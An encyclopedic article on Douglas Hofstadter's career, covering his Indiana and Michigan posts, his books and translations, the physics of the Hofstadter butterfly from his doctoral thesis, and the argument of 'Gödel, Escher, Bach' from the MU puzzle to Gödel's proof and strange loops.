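# Douglas Hofstadter: career, books and research, from the butterfly spectrum to Indiana University

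## Education, university posts, books and honors

Douglas Hofstadter (born in New York City on 15 February 1945) is an American cognitive scientist and writer who trained as a physicist. His first book, "Gödel, Escher, Bach: an Eternal Golden Braid" (1979, GEB for short), is about minds and mathematics and won a Pulitzer Prize. He has spent most of his career at Indiana University, working on computer models of analogy-making, the ability to see two situations as the same at some level of description. Physicists mostly know him for a graph that first appeared in his doctoral thesis, cognitive scientists for the computer models, and general readers for GEB, because the three were published in different places for different audiences.

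Cognitive science is the study of how minds work, and it draws on psychology, computer science, linguistics, philosophy and neuroscience. Many cognitive scientists, including Hofstadter, write programs to state a theory of some mental process precisely enough to test it.

### Education and posts

Hofstadter grew up on the Stanford University campus, where his father, the physicist Robert Hofstadter, was a professor. His father won a Nobel Prize in 1961 for experiments on the structure of the atomic nucleus. Hofstadter told Indiana University's campus newspaper, the Indiana Daily Student, that his father's success had given him "a sort of unconscious inner sense of worth".

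Hofstadter took a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Stanford in 1965 and began graduate study in the same subject, but left when he felt unable to keep up. Many years later he called this a "hugely bitter blow to my ego". He then switched to physics at the University of Oregon, where he received a master's degree in 1972 and a doctorate in 1975. Those dates come from Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *Douglas Hofstadter*, a short biography that mistakenly gives his middle name as Robert instead of Richard. An old Indiana faculty page, also titled *Douglas Hofstadter*, gives the same year for the doctorate.

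Hofstadter's thesis, supervised by the physicist Gregory Wannier, dealt with the energies of electrons in a crystal in a magnetic field. It led to the graph that physicists now call the Hofstadter butterfly, which he published in a journal article in 1976. Physicists still work with the graph, and Satija (2026) marked its 50th anniversary in the Physics World article *Hofstadter's butterfly turns 50*.

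In 1977 the computer science department at Indiana University hired Hofstadter, who had no degree in computer science. Swaine (1995) described his arrival in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, a magazine column on Hofstadter's later book of that name. Swaine had recently taken a master's degree in the department and heard from its secretary that the faculty thought the appointment a coup. The catalog description of Hofstadter's first class was so odd that Swaine signed up to audit it. The class discussed the manuscript of GEB, a fat, ring-bound photocopy with no page numbers. Hofstadter had been sending it to publishers without success and wanted the students' comments. Basic Books accepted it soon afterwards. Swaine was writing from memory more than fifteen years later, but the account explains how Hofstadter could publish a book of more than 700 pages within two years of being hired.

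At Indiana, Hofstadter also began to write programs that model thinking. He continued this work during a sabbatical year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), beginning in 1983, in the laboratory of Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. The title page of his memo from the sabbatical, *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter, 1984), lists him as both an associate professor of computer science at Indiana and a visiting scientist at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

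He left Indiana in 1984, not long after the sabbatical, for the University of Michigan, which appointed him professor of psychology and gave him the Walgreen Chair for the Study of Human Understanding. Within ten years of his doctorate he had held posts in computer science and psychology, but none in physics. In 1988 he returned to Indiana as College of Arts and Sciences Professor of cognitive science and computer science, and he has stayed there since, apart from visits elsewhere. In 1997, according to Stanford University's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*, he was a visiting scholar at a Stanford center for computer-assisted research in the humanities and organized public debates on whether computers were approaching human creativity.

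The 1988 post gave Hofstadter unusual freedom. J. Michael Dunn, a retired dean who had worked with him, told the Indiana Daily Student that Hofstadter could choose his departments and change them as his interests changed. For some years Hofstadter held adjunct titles in philosophy, psychology, comparative literature, and history and philosophy of science, though he has described his role in most of those departments as nominal.

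Indiana University's pages differ slightly on Hofstadter's current title. *Programs by Campus*, the faculty list in the 2025–2026 bulletin, gives it as "College of Arts and Sciences Distinguished Professor of Cognitive Science and Comparative Literature". An undated directory entry, *Douglas Hofstadter*, lists him as Distinguished Professor in cognitive science and only adjunct professor in comparative literature. The bulletin is the better authority because it is dated and gives the title in full. Older descriptions, including one in the student newspaper in 2009, give computer science as the second field. The change fits the direction of his books, several of which are about translation.

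Both pages also name Hofstadter as director of the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition (CRCC), the small center where he and his graduate students build their programs. Indiana University's *People at the CRCC*, which is some years old, calls him its founder and says he had directed it for more than twenty-five years. The current bulletin indicates that he still directs it at 81. It also lists him as a graduate faculty member who may supervise doctoral dissertations.

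### The main books

The list leaves out forewords and most edited volumes, including the new edition of "Gödel's Proof" that Hofstadter edited in 2002. The book, a short introduction by Ernest Nagel and James R. Newman, had impressed him deeply when he was young.

- "Gödel, Escher, Bach: an Eternal Golden Braid" (1979): on self-reference in logic, art and music, and how a mind could arise from mindless parts.
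- "The Mind's I" (1981): an anthology on self and soul, edited with the philosopher Daniel Dennett.
- "Metamagical Themas" (1985): his columns for the magazine Scientific American, with other essays and a postscript to each piece.
- "Ambigrammi" (1987): on his lettering designs, published only in Italian.
- "Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies" (1995): a report on the computer models, written with his students in the Fluid Analogies Research Group (FARG).
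- "Le Ton beau de Marot" (1997): on language and the translation of poetry.
- "Eugene Onegin" (1999): a translation of Alexander Pushkin's Russian novel in verse.
- "I Am a Strange Loop" (2007): a return to GEB's argument about the self.
- "The Discovery of Dawn" (2007): a translation of an Italian novel by the politician Walter Veltroni.
- "That Mad Ache" (2009): a translation of a French novel by Françoise Sagan, bound with "Translator, Trader", an essay on translating it.
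- "Surfaces and Essences" (2013): on analogy as the basis of thought, written with Emmanuel Sander and published in French and English versions.
- "Ambigrammia: Between Creation and Discovery" (2025): a large collection of the lettering designs, with their history.

"Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies" was the first book that Amazon sold, in April 1995. Hofstadter learned of this about five years later from a friend's e-mail and told the Indiana Daily Student that it would be "like cheating" to count it as a distinction.

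### Translation

Hofstadter's view of translation came out of his research on analogy and predates his books on translation. In the 1984 MIT memo, he described translation as a rich source of hard analogy problems because it provides two large, ready-made frameworks, each consisting of a language and its culture. The original text corresponds to a small region of one framework, and the translator has to find the region of the other where things play the same roles.

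The memo uses two terms for how concepts are arranged in a language. Topology describes which concepts lie near which others, and topography describes which concepts stand out as important. No two languages match in both. A literal translator takes the nearest available point in the new language for each point in the old one, and so often loses whatever the original conveyed by allusion or connotation. A deep translator first works out which concepts stand out in the text and how they are related, then looks for a set of concepts in the new language with relations as similar as possible, even if the individual words lie further away. But a translator who moves too far produces something overly abstract or metaphorical. Hofstadter had no formula for the right distance and called the balance a critical focus of the research.

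"Le Ton beau de Marot", subtitled "In Praise of the Music of Language", examines that balance through a single poem, "Ma mignonne", in which the sixteenth-century French poet Clément Marot wishes a sick girl a quick recovery. The poem has 28 lines of three syllables each, in rhyming couplets. The form is so tight that an English translator has to give up either some of the literal sense or the three-syllable lines and rhymes. The book contains 88 translations, by Hofstadter and others, that balance form and meaning in different ways. The poem is short enough for a reader to keep all of it in mind while comparing them, so it serves the same purpose as the small artificial worlds in which Hofstadter's programs operate.

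Hofstadter's wife, Carol, died of a brain tumor in 1993, when their two children were young. He dedicated the book to the children as "living sparks of their Mommy's soul". In it he also jokes that he is "pilingual", because his partial command of every language he has studied adds up to 3.14159... languages.

Hofstadter is fluent in French and Italian but less so in Russian, which makes "Eugene Onegin" the boldest of his translations. Pushkin wrote the novel in fourteen-line stanzas with a fixed rhyme pattern, and Hofstadter's English version keeps both throughout. It appeared in 1999, two hundred years after Pushkin's birth. He kept studying the original, and by 2009 he had memorized about 1,000 of its 5,000 lines, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *IU Professor Known for Lifetime of Achievements* (2009).

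The two prose translations have fewer formal constraints, but Hofstadter used wordplay in them too. Sagan's novel "La Chamade" takes its title from a French expression for a wildly beating heart, and "mad ache" in the English title is an anagram of "chamade". The title of the accompanying essay, "Translator, Trader", plays on the Italian saying that a translator is a traitor (traduttore, traditore). In Hofstadter's version, the translator is a trader who gives up one thing in the text to get another.

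### Ambigrams

An ambigram is a written word drawn so that it can be read in more than one way, usually by turning the page upside down or holding it up to a mirror. A few words, such as SWIMS in plain capitals, already read the same after a half-turn. For most words, the designer has to distort the letters so that every stroke is part of one letter when the page is upright and part of another when it is turned. The second reading may be the same word or a different one. It is hard to distort each letter enough for the second reading while keeping it recognizable in the first.

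Hofstadter coined the term "ambigram" in 1983–84 from the Latin prefix for "both" and the Greek suffix for "writing". In *Ambigrams and the Mechanisms of Creativity*, the announcement of a seminar for art and cognitive science students at Indiana, he noted that a few ambigrams are more than a century old and that the wider public discovered them through Dan Brown's thriller "Angels and Demons". He and a couple of friends had by then been drawing them for decades. He also wrote the foreword to "Inversions" (1981), a book by fellow ambigram designer Scott Kim.

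"Ambigrammi" (1987) contains 200 of Hofstadter's designs and a long dialogue between him and his alter ego, Egbert G. Gebstadter. Its Italian subtitle describes ambigrams as an ideal microcosm for the study of creativity. This is plausible, up to a point, because the task is small, the constraints are plain, and anyone who can read can judge the result at a glance. "Ambigrammia", which Yale University Press published in 2025, presents hundreds more, nearly all his own, and explains how particular designs came about. Its subtitle, "Between Creation and Discovery", points to the question of how far a designer makes an ambigram and how far he finds one that the shapes of the letters already allowed.

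### Prizes and elections

GEB brought Hofstadter most of his early honors. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Douglas R. Hofstadter* lists it as the 1980 winner in General Nonfiction, chosen with the help of a three-member jury led by the editor Norman Cousins. The prize was worth $1,000. Many accounts, including a page by the University of Oregon, where Hofstadter took his doctorate, wrongly date the prize to 1979. The book came out that year, but the Pulitzers go to books from the year before. The National Book Critics Circle dates its awards by year of publication and lists GEB as a 1979 finalist in general nonfiction. The other finalists included Joan Didion and Tom Wolfe, and the award went to Telford Taylor's "Munich".

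GEB also won the American Book Award for a science hardcover in 1980. The National Book Award went by that name at the time, so lists that credit the book with both count one award twice. Stanford University's *Hofstadter 2000 Lecture features Pulitzer Prize-winning scientist* (2000) and a list of past winners in Minnesota State University Moorhead's *National Book Awards* both give the year as 1980.

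Hofstadter then received a Guggenheim Fellowship, which pays for a period of independent work, for 1980–81, according to the old faculty page. He has been unenthusiastic about prizes in general and thinks it is sad to seek them, but he told the Indiana Daily Student that the Pulitzer was "a very major piece of good luck" and that the university gave him a great deal of freedom. That freedom may have been the prize's most useful effect, since his later work ranged well beyond one department.

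In 1988 the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, an American organization that examines claims of the paranormal, gave Hofstadter its highest honor, the In Praise of Reason award. His book "I Am a Strange Loop" won the 2007 Los Angeles Times Book Prize for science and technology, which the newspaper presented on 25 April 2008 (Los Angeles Times, 2008).

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences and the American Philosophical Society, which takes members from all fields, both elected Hofstadter in April 2009. The Academy's *Douglas R. Hofstadter* confirms the year of his election there and lists him under biological sciences, with neurosciences as his specialty, though it describes him as a cognitive scientist, nonfiction writer and translator. According to the Indiana Daily Student, he was the first Indiana faculty member to combine a Pulitzer with election to both societies. Herman B Wells,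 a Philosophical Society member and for many years Indiana's president, had tried and failed to get him elected to that society about fifteen years earlier.

The Royal Society of Sciences in Uppsala, Sweden, elected Hofstadter a member in 2010. Indiana University gave him its Bicentennial Medal in 2020, one of many it awarded that year.

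## The physics doctorate and the Hofstadter butterfly

The butterfly is a graph of the energies that an electron can have in a flat crystal placed in a magnetic field. Physicists had been trying to work out those energies for about forty years when Gregory Wannier suggested the problem to Hofstadter at the University of Oregon. Hofstadter was working on it by the spring of 1974, after about six years as a graduate student in physics. He had given up on particle physics because he found its theories ugly, and until then he had looked down on the physics of solids as close to engineering. He tells the story in an essay in *Schmetterlinge im Festkörper*, a booklet by Forstner, Hofstadter and colleagues (2004), which accompanied an exhibition at the University of Regensburg in Germany.

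### The problem

An electron in a crystal with no magnetic field can have any energy within certain continuous ranges, called Bloch bands. In a magnetic field with no crystal, an electron moving in a plane travels in circles and can have only certain evenly spaced energies, called Landau levels. Wannier wanted to know what happens to a single Bloch band as a magnetic field slowly increases from zero. Satija (2025) explains in *The Hofstadter Butterfly* that the difficulty comes from the competition between two lengths, the spacing of the atoms and the magnetic length, which sets the scale of the electron's orbits and shrinks as the field grows.

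The field's strength enters the problem as a pure number, the flux per cell. This is the magnetic flux through one unit cell of the crystal (field strength times area) divided by the flux quantum, a constant of nature. Wannier told Hofstadter that if this number is a fraction p/q in lowest terms, the band splits into q smaller bands. Nobody knew what happened when the number was irrational.

Hofstadter thought this was close to nonsense. The fractions 1/3, 10/31 and 100/301 are almost equal, yet they were supposed to give 3, 31 and 301 bands. Fractions that are arbitrarily close together can have very different denominators, so the slightest change in the field could change the number of bands enormously. Every irrational number also has fractions arbitrarily close to it, and he could not see how the difference between rational and irrational values could matter physically. But the problem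 also attracted him. As a mathematics student at Stanford, he had discovered a function, named INT, that jumps at every rational number and is continuous at every irrational one. Its graph consists of infinitely many distorted copies of itself.

### Harper's equation

The simplest model has a square grid of atoms and an electron that can hop only from one atom to its nearest neighbors. Philip Harper derived the equation for it in 1955, after the physicist Rudolf Peierls had proposed the problem to him for a thesis, according to Avron and Osadchy (2018) in *Butterflies and topological quantum numbers*. For a square grid it reads:

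ψ(n+1) + ψ(n−1) + 2 cos(2πφn − k) ψ(n) = E ψ(n)

Here n numbers the columns of atoms, and ψ(n) is the amplitude of the electron's wave in column n. The flux per cell is φ. The angle k is the change in the wave's phase from one atom to the next within a column. E is the energy, in units of the hopping strength. An electron can have the energy E if, for some k, the equation has a solution that stays bounded as n goes to infinity in both directions.

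With no field, φ is 0 and the cosine is the same in every column. A wave whose phase changes by a fixed angle κ from column to column then solves the equation, with E = 2 cos κ + 2 cos k. Each cosine can take any value from −1 to 1, so the energies fill one band from −4 to 4.

At φ = 1/2 the angle inside the cosine grows by half a turn with each column, so the third term on the left alternates between +2 cos k and −2 cos k times the amplitude. The even and odd columns now need separate amplitudes, A and B, with the same phase change κ from each column to the next. Harper's equation becomes a pair of equations:

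(E − 2 cos k) A = 2 cos κ · B

(E + 2 cos k) B = 2 cos κ · A

Eliminating A and B gives E² = 4 cos² k + 4 cos² κ. The right-hand side can take any value from 0 to 8, so E runs from −2√2 to 0 and from 0 to 2√2. These are the two bands that Wannier's rule predicts, and they touch at zero.

The same method explains the rule for any fraction. At flux p/q, moving along by q columns adds p whole turns to the angle, so the pattern of cosines repeats every q columns. That leaves q equations in q amplitudes, and eliminating the amplitudes gives a polynomial of degree q in E. For flux 1/3 the result is E³ − 6E = 2 cos 3k + 2 cos 3κ. The right-hand side ranges from −4 to 4 as the two angles vary, so the possible energies are those that put the left-hand side in the same range. On a graph, the polynomial's curve crosses this horizontal strip q times, and each crossing gives one band. Hofstadter called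 the bands "fat roots" of the polynomial, because an ordinary root is the single point where a curve crosses the axis. The curve never turns back inside the strip, but it can turn at the edge, where two bands then touch, as they do at zero energy whenever q is even.

Hofstadter solved the cases of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 by hand. From these he also got 2/3 and 3/4, because fluxes equally far from 1/2 have the same spectrum. He got stuck at q = 5, because equations of the second, third and fourth degree have general solutions in terms of roots, but equations of the fifth degree or higher do not. He turned to a computer to compare 1/5 with 2/5, the first two fractions with the same denominator that might have different spectra.

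### How the spectra nest

The table gives the bands that follow from Harper's equation, to two decimal places.

| Flux per cell | Bands |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4 to 4 |
| 1/2 | −2.83 to 0; 0 to 2.83 |
| 1/3 | −2.73 to −2; −0.73 to 0.73; 2 to 2.73 |
| 1/5 | −2.97 to −2.90; −1.35 to −0.90; −0.38 to 0.38; 0.90 to 1.35; 2.90 to 2.97 |
| 2/5 | −2.62 to −2.33; −2.18 to −1.71; −0.18 to 0.18; 1.71 to 2.18; 2.33 to 2.62 |

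Both 1/5 and 2/5 give five bands, but at 2/5 the outer bands form close pairs, with one band alone in the middle. Hofstadter wrote this pattern as 2-1-2. He noticed that 2/5 equals 1/(2 + 1/2), and that the denominator of the inner 1/2 equals the number of bands in each outer pair. Such nested fractions are called continued fractions. The Russian physicist Mark Azbel' had already speculated that the continued fraction of the flux might explain the spectrum.

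The case that convinced Hofstadter was 5/17. Its seventeen bands fall into three groups of 5, 7 and 5, with the patterns 2-1-2, 2-3-2 and 2-1-2. The two outer groups are small, slightly distorted copies of the whole spectrum at 2/5, and the middle group is a copy of the spectrum at 2/7. The continued fraction 5/17 = 1/(3 + 2/5) contains 2/5, the flux for the outer copies. Expanding the 2/5 gives 5/17 = 1/(3 + 1/(2 + 1/2)), and the final 1/2 corresponds to the pairs of bands within each outer copy. Fractions with longer expansions have more levels of clusters within clusters.

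This also dealt with the puzzle about neighboring fractions. The 31 bands at 10/31 lie in clusters near the three bands at 1/3, so at low resolution the two spectra look alike. The number of bands jumps from one fraction to the next, but the energies they cover change gradually. An irrational flux has a continued fraction that never ends, so its spectrum has clusters at every level. In *Bumping into the Butterfly, When I Was But a Bud*, the abstract of a later talk, Hofstadter wrote that the distinction between rational and irrational fields had "melted away".

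### Regensburg and Oregon

Hofstadter did this work in Regensburg, where he arrived in September 1974. Wannier had a six-month fellowship there to study the problem with Gustav Obermair, who held a chair in physics, and Obermair's assistant Alexander Rauh. Theoretical physicists rarely used computers then, and Hofstadter was a little ashamed to give up on solving the equation by mathematics alone. Obermair offered him a new Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator that stood unused in a corridor. The machine, an HP 9820A, was programmable and weighed nearly 40 pounds, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Ten Martini’ Proof Uses Number Theory To Explain Quantum Fractals*.

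The hard part of the programming was finding all q roots of a polynomial that swings between enormous values over a very short distance. The program had to slow its search near each root, handle huge numbers close by, and fit in a tiny memory. Hofstadter later described it as, in a way, his first project in artificial intelligence. He left it running overnight and in the morning plotted the results by hand with colored pens. The group named the machine Rumpelstilzchen, after the fairy-tale figure who spins straw into gold at night. As the points accumulated, Hofstadter saw that the graph resembled INT and contained smaller copies of itself. He called the graph Gplot. The G stood sometimes for "gold" and sometimes for "God".

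Hofstadter showed the graph to Wannier, Obermair and Rauh around mid-November. Obermair and Rauh were interested but did not know what to make of it. A few days later Wannier called him in and told him that the work was "pure numerology" and could not become a thesis. He said Hofstadter could write a "library thesis" summarizing other people's research and mention his own ideas in an appendix. Hofstadter wrote this down about thirty years later, but Hans-Joachim Schellnhuber, then a student in the next office, also remembered Wannier's doubts. He recalled in an interview for the Regensburg booklet that Wannier and Obermair had agreed one day that Hofstadter was on the wrong track and would probably not get his doctorate. By that account, Obermair was more doubtful than Hofstadter realized.

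Hofstadter then tried to prove that the graph was nested, as he had once done for INT. He set himself a deadline of 15 February 1975, his thirtieth birthday, but missed it and never found the proof. He could show only that, if the graph had the structure he saw, nearby fluxes had similar spectra and a variant of the continued fraction gave the clusters level by level. In March he presented the work in Warsaw at his first physics colloquium, where nobody called it numerology.

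Back in Oregon the quarrel got worse. After one of Hofstadter's talks, Wannier stormed into his office and, in front of three office-mates, accused Hofstadter of insulting him. Late that spring Hofstadter found another HP 9820A, with a plotter attached, in a colleague's laboratory. It ran for three weeks and calculated the bands for every fraction between 0 and 1/2 with a denominator below 50. He also had it enlarge small regions of the graph and remove the distortion, so that anyone could compare them with the whole. In one place he went down two levels. Wannier looked at the plots, accepted the result at once and apologized. Hofstadter did not know what had changed Wannier's mind, but the enlargements provided evidence that the previous autumn's colored graph had not.

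Hofstadter defended his thesis, *The Energy Levels of Bloch Electrons in a Magnetic Field*, in December 1975. The graph is on page 137, which delighted him because physicists attach near-mystical importance to that number. Physical Review B published his article on the work in 1976. One referee, the physicist Leo Falicov, compared reading it to listening to a Mozart symphony.

### Credit for the discovery

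Rauh's own account in the booklet instead emphasizes what he, Obermair and Wannier supplied, without which, he writes, Hofstadter's thesis would not have been possible. Rauh had proposed studying the simplest nontrivial crystal. Wannier reduced that problem to an equation on a two-dimensional grid, apparently within a day, and presented it on an office door that doubled as a blackboard. Rauh announced that he could solve it on the spot. He could not, but his attempt reduced it to one dimension, and Hofstadter later recognized the result as Harper's equation. Obermair found a test, based on the trace of a matrix, for deciding which energies the calculator should accept. Rauh thought that this test and the exact properties of the spectrum that Hofstadter and Wannier had proved mattered more than the long hours of computing.

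The two accounts are compatible. Hofstadter also says that others had found the equation and the method of turning it into a polynomial, though only in a few lines of a long essay. Rauh calls the computer's output raw material and credits Hofstadter with the real intellectual achievement of extracting three basic properties from the data and deriving the nesting from them. The group supplied the tools, and Hofstadter saw the pattern and defended it when the group's senior member rejected it.

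Dieter Langbein, who had worked with Falicov in Chicago, published a coarse plot of half the butterfly in 1969, but Hofstadter learned of it only years after his own discovery. Langbein had not noticed that the graph contained copies of itself, which supports crediting Hofstadter with seeing that structure. Hofstadter attributed the difference to training, since Langbein had never seen INT, and called himself the luckier of the two.

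### The quantum Hall effect

When a current flows through a thin conductor in a magnetic field, a voltage appears at right angles to the current. The ratio of the current to this voltage is the Hall conductance. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing discovered that the Hall conductance of some very thin conductors is always a whole-number multiple of e²/h, where e is the charge of the electron and h is Planck's constant. David Thouless and three colleagues used Hofstadter's model to explain this in 1982. If electrons fill all the energies below one of the butterfly's gaps, the Hall conductance is a whole number times e²/h, and that number stays the same when the field changes slightly. The work contributed to Thouless's share of the 2016 Nobel Prize in Physics.

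In 1978 Wannier and his former student Francisco Claro returned to the butterfly, and Wannier found that its gaps follow straight lines when the share of electron states below each gap, ρ, is plotted instead of the energy. The lines obey ρ = σφ + τ, where φ is the flux and σ and τ are whole numbers, and σ later turned out to be the number in the Hall conductance. At flux 1/3, for example, one third of the states lie below the lower gap, so σ is 1 and τ is 0. Two thirds lie below the upper gap, where σ is −1 and τ is 1. Other whole numbers also satisfy the formula at a single flux, and the rule of Thouless and his colleagues selects the σ closest to zero. The model leaves out the forces between electrons and the disorder in real materials, and Avron and Osadchy point out that both play a part in the actual Hall effect.

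### The ten martini problem

Hofstadter's calculator could handle only rational fluxes, but he saw that as the fractions approached an irrational number, the bands looked more and more like a Cantor set. The standard example starts with a line segment, removes the middle third, then removes the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. This leaves infinitely many points, with gaps between them at every scale. In 1981 the mathematician Mark Kac offered ten martinis to anyone who could prove that the spectrum at irrational flux is a Cantor set.

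Mathematicians proved the conjecture for one class of irrational numbers after another. Kac awarded three martinis for a partial result in 1982 and died two years later. Joaquim Puig settled all but a few classes, and Artur Avila and Svetlana Jitomirskaya dealt with the rest in a proof they posted in 2005. Their method worked only for certain irrational numbers, so the complete solution combined different arguments. The method also failed for more realistic versions of the equation. Quanta Magazine reported in August 2025 that Lingrui Ge, Jitomirskaya and Jiangong You had found a single proof that also covers many of those versions.

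The spectrum is also very thin. The abstract of Jitomirskaya's prize talk *The Hofstadter's butterfly* lists a proof that its Hausdorff dimension is at most 1/2 at every irrational flux. By comparison, a line has dimension 1, a single point 0, and the middle-thirds set about 0.63. These theorems confirm Hofstadter's guess about irrational fields. They do not by themselves prove that the whole graph consists of copies of itself, because a set can have gaps at every scale without repeating its pattern.

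### Experiments

The unit cell of an ordinary crystal is so small that a flux per cell near 1 would require a field of tens of thousands of tesla. The strongest magnets reach about 100 tesla, and only for a fraction of a second, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Net Fractal Butterfly*. Experimenters therefore look for materials with larger cells. Around 2001 a German group found signs of the butterfly's gaps in a semiconductor with an artificial lattice.

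In 2013, three groups found evidence of the butterfly in graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. Physics World's *Hofstadter's butterfly spotted in graphene* lists teams at Columbia and Manchester, which published in Nature, and one at MIT, which released a preprint. Graphene laid on boron nitride, which has a similar honeycomb structure, forms a repeating pattern much larger than either material's own cells. The researchers measured how well the stack conducted electricity and found jumps where the butterfly's gaps should be. These jumps were evidence that the energy levels split, but the researchers did not measure the energies themselves.

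A Princeton team measured the energies directly and published the results in Nature in 2025. The researchers were studying superconductivity in two sheets of graphene twisted slightly against each other, and one sample had come out at the wrong angle. They examined it anyway with a scanning tunneling microscope, which can measure electron energies, and saw the levels split into bands as the magnetic field changed. The team reported that the pattern repeated on different scales. Hofstadter told Scientific American, for *Physicists Catch a Quantum Butterfly Spreading Its Wings*, that he did not plan to read the paper. He said all the claimed confirmations he had seen were "extremely coarse-grained" and none came close to showing real nesting. His remark therefore does not assess the Princeton data, but it sets a higher standard than finding the first few splits, because he had fought for the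 discovery that the copies go on forever.

### Leaving physics

By the time the article appeared, Hofstadter expected to get a tenure-track job in physics without trouble, even though such jobs were scarce. In the Regensburg essay, he gives two reasons for leaving the field anyway. The first was that physics had always been a struggle. His taste clashed with that of other physicists in every branch he tried, and he doubted that he would make a second discovery. His first discovery had depended on luck: he had studied continued fractions, he liked programming, Wannier happened to teach at Oregon, and nobody else had yet noticed the pattern. He thought he would probably soon be as confused and discouraged as he had been for most of graduate school.

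The second reason was GEB, which he had begun to sketch before he took up Wannier's problem. By the end of the doctorate he was absorbed in its questions about consciousness, the self and intelligence, and convinced that he had something original to contribute. He decided to "quit while [he] was ahead".

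## "Gödel, Escher, Bach" and the Scientific American columns

### From a letter to a book

The questions that drew Hofstadter away from physics began in his teens. His youngest sister, Molly, had brain damage, and a book about the brain that his parents bought made him wonder how a physical object could support a self. At 14 or 15 he read "Gödel's Proof" and learned that a mathematical statement can be about itself. He told this story in *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim.

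He had put both interests aside by the time he was a physics student. Then, in about 1972, he picked up a book on mathematical logic by Howard DeLong in the University of Oregon bookstore and could not stop thinking about it. Later, in a library in Boulder, Colorado, he wrote a friend a 32-page letter about consciousness, codes, computers and self-reference, and thought he had covered about half of what he had to say. He never wrote the other half, and instead, in the fall of 1973, wrote about 200 pages in pen under the title "Gödel's Theorem and the Human Brain".

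Bach and Escher came in later, more or less by chance. DeLong's book reprinted Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a Tortoise, and Hofstadter tried writing some of his own with the same characters. He headed one "FUGUE" on a whim. He admitted in an essay quoted in *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) that it was not a fugue, but the word gave him the idea of writing dialogues in the form of Bach's fugues and canons. His father read an early draft and suggested more pictures. Hofstadter realized that he had been thinking all along of the paradoxical prints of the Dutch artist M. C. Escher without showing them to the reader.

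Hofstadter wrote the final version of "Gödel, Escher, Bach" at Stanford between 1975 and 1977, and typeset it himself with software written by his friend Pentti Kanerva. He recalls that Basic Books was the twelfth publisher he tried. The book has 777 pages and alternates dialogues with chapters, so readers usually encounter an idea as a game before they read the explanation. In "Crab Canon", for example, the second half repeats the lines of the first half in reverse order with the speakers exchanged, much as one voice in a musical crab canon plays the other's notes backward. The subjects include Zen, DNA, ant colonies and Hofstadter's own butterfly, but one argument runs through the book.

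### The MU puzzle

The argument starts with formal systems. A formal system consists of some starting strings of symbols and rules for deriving new strings from them. Hofstadter's first example uses only the letters M, I and U. It has one starting string, MI, and four rules:

1. If a string ends in I, you may add U at the end (MI gives MIU).
2. You may double everything after the M (MIU gives MIUIU).
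3. You may replace III with U (MIIII gives MUI or MIU).
4. You may delete UU (MUUI gives MI).

The puzzle is to derive MU. Most people begin by applying the rules. Doubling three times gives M followed by eight I's. Rule 3 turns six of them into UU, and rule 4 deletes the UU, leaving MII, which still contains two I's.

MU cannot be derived from MI because the number of I's never becomes a multiple of three, and MU has zero I's, which is a multiple of three. MI has one I. Rules 1 and 4 do not change the number. Rule 2 doubles it and Rule 3 subtracts three, and neither operation can produce a multiple of three from a number that isn't already a multiple of three.

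A computer that only applied the rules would produce strings forever without revealing this. The proof requires reasoning about the system from outside, and it replaces a question about strings with a question about numbers. Hofstadter later extends this approach by coding M as 3, I as 1 and U as 0, so MI becomes 31 and MU becomes 30. Each rule then becomes an arithmetic operation. Rule 1, for example, multiplies any number ending in 1 by ten, so 31 gives 310, the code for MIU. Asking whether the rules can produce MU is now the same as asking whether these operations can turn 31 into 30.

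### Gödel's sentence

Between 1910 and 1913 Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead published "Principia Mathematica", a formal system meant as a foundation for all of mathematics. Russell had found a paradox in the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, and he designed the system to exclude all self-reference. The mathematician David Hilbert wanted proof that such a system was consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and complete (it proves every truth). In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can be complete.

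Hofstadter explains the proof with a simpler system for whole numbers, which he calls Typographical Number Theory, or TNT. In TNT the string (S0+S0)=SS0 means that 1 + 1 = 2, because S stands for "the number after". The proof has four main steps.

Gödel first gave every string a code number. In Hofstadter's version, each symbol has a three-digit code. The code for 0 is 666 and the code for the equals sign is 111, so 0=0 becomes 666,111,666. A proof is a series of strings, so it has a code number too.

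The rules for deriving strings then become arithmetic operations, as in the MU puzzle. "This series of strings proves that string" becomes a statement that two numbers are related in a certain way. TNT is a system for making statements about numbers, so it can express this statement. Its strings now have two meanings, one about numbers and one about TNT.

The next step is to construct a string that refers to itself. A string cannot contain its own code number, because the number is longer than the string, so Gödel used a description instead. Filling the blank in a formula with the formula's own code number produces what can be called the formula's self-filling. If the formula "There is no proof of the self-filling of formula number __" has code number u, then putting u in the blank gives a sentence, G: "There is no proof of the self-filling of formula number u." The self-filling of formula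 number u is G, so G states that G has no proof in TNT, although on its face it is only a very long statement about whole numbers.

If TNT could prove G, then G would be false, and TNT would have proved a falsehood. So if TNT proves only truths, it cannot prove G. That is what G states, so G is true. Adding G to the starting strings does not help, because the enlarged system has a new unprovable sentence of its own.

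### From formal systems to selves

Hofstadter was more interested in how Gödel found his limit than in the limit itself. Russell had tried to exclude self-reference, but a system that can describe numbers well enough can also describe itself. Hofstadter calls this a strange loop, a path through the levels of a hierarchy that ends where it began. In Gödel's proof, the path leads from strings of symbols up to statements about strings, which are themselves strings. Escher's "Drawing Hands", in which two hands draw each other, is a visual example.

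To extend this argument to minds, Hofstadter needs a claim about meaning. The rules of TNT manipulate symbols without regard to what they stand for, but the symbols still stand for something because the patterns they form match facts about numbers. In his preface to the 1999 edition, Hofstadter argues that meaning is just this kind of correspondence, and that it comes in degrees.

He then applies the claim to the brain. A neuron fires according to physical laws and understands nothing. An ant understands nothing about its colony either, but the colony responds sensibly to its surroundings. In the same way, large patterns of activity in the brain, which Hofstadter calls symbols, come to stand for things in the world. A human brain also has to keep track of the person it belongs to, including that person's body, habits, memories and thoughts. The symbol for this person affects the person's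 decisions, the results of those decisions alter the symbol, and on Hofstadter's account this strange loop is the self.

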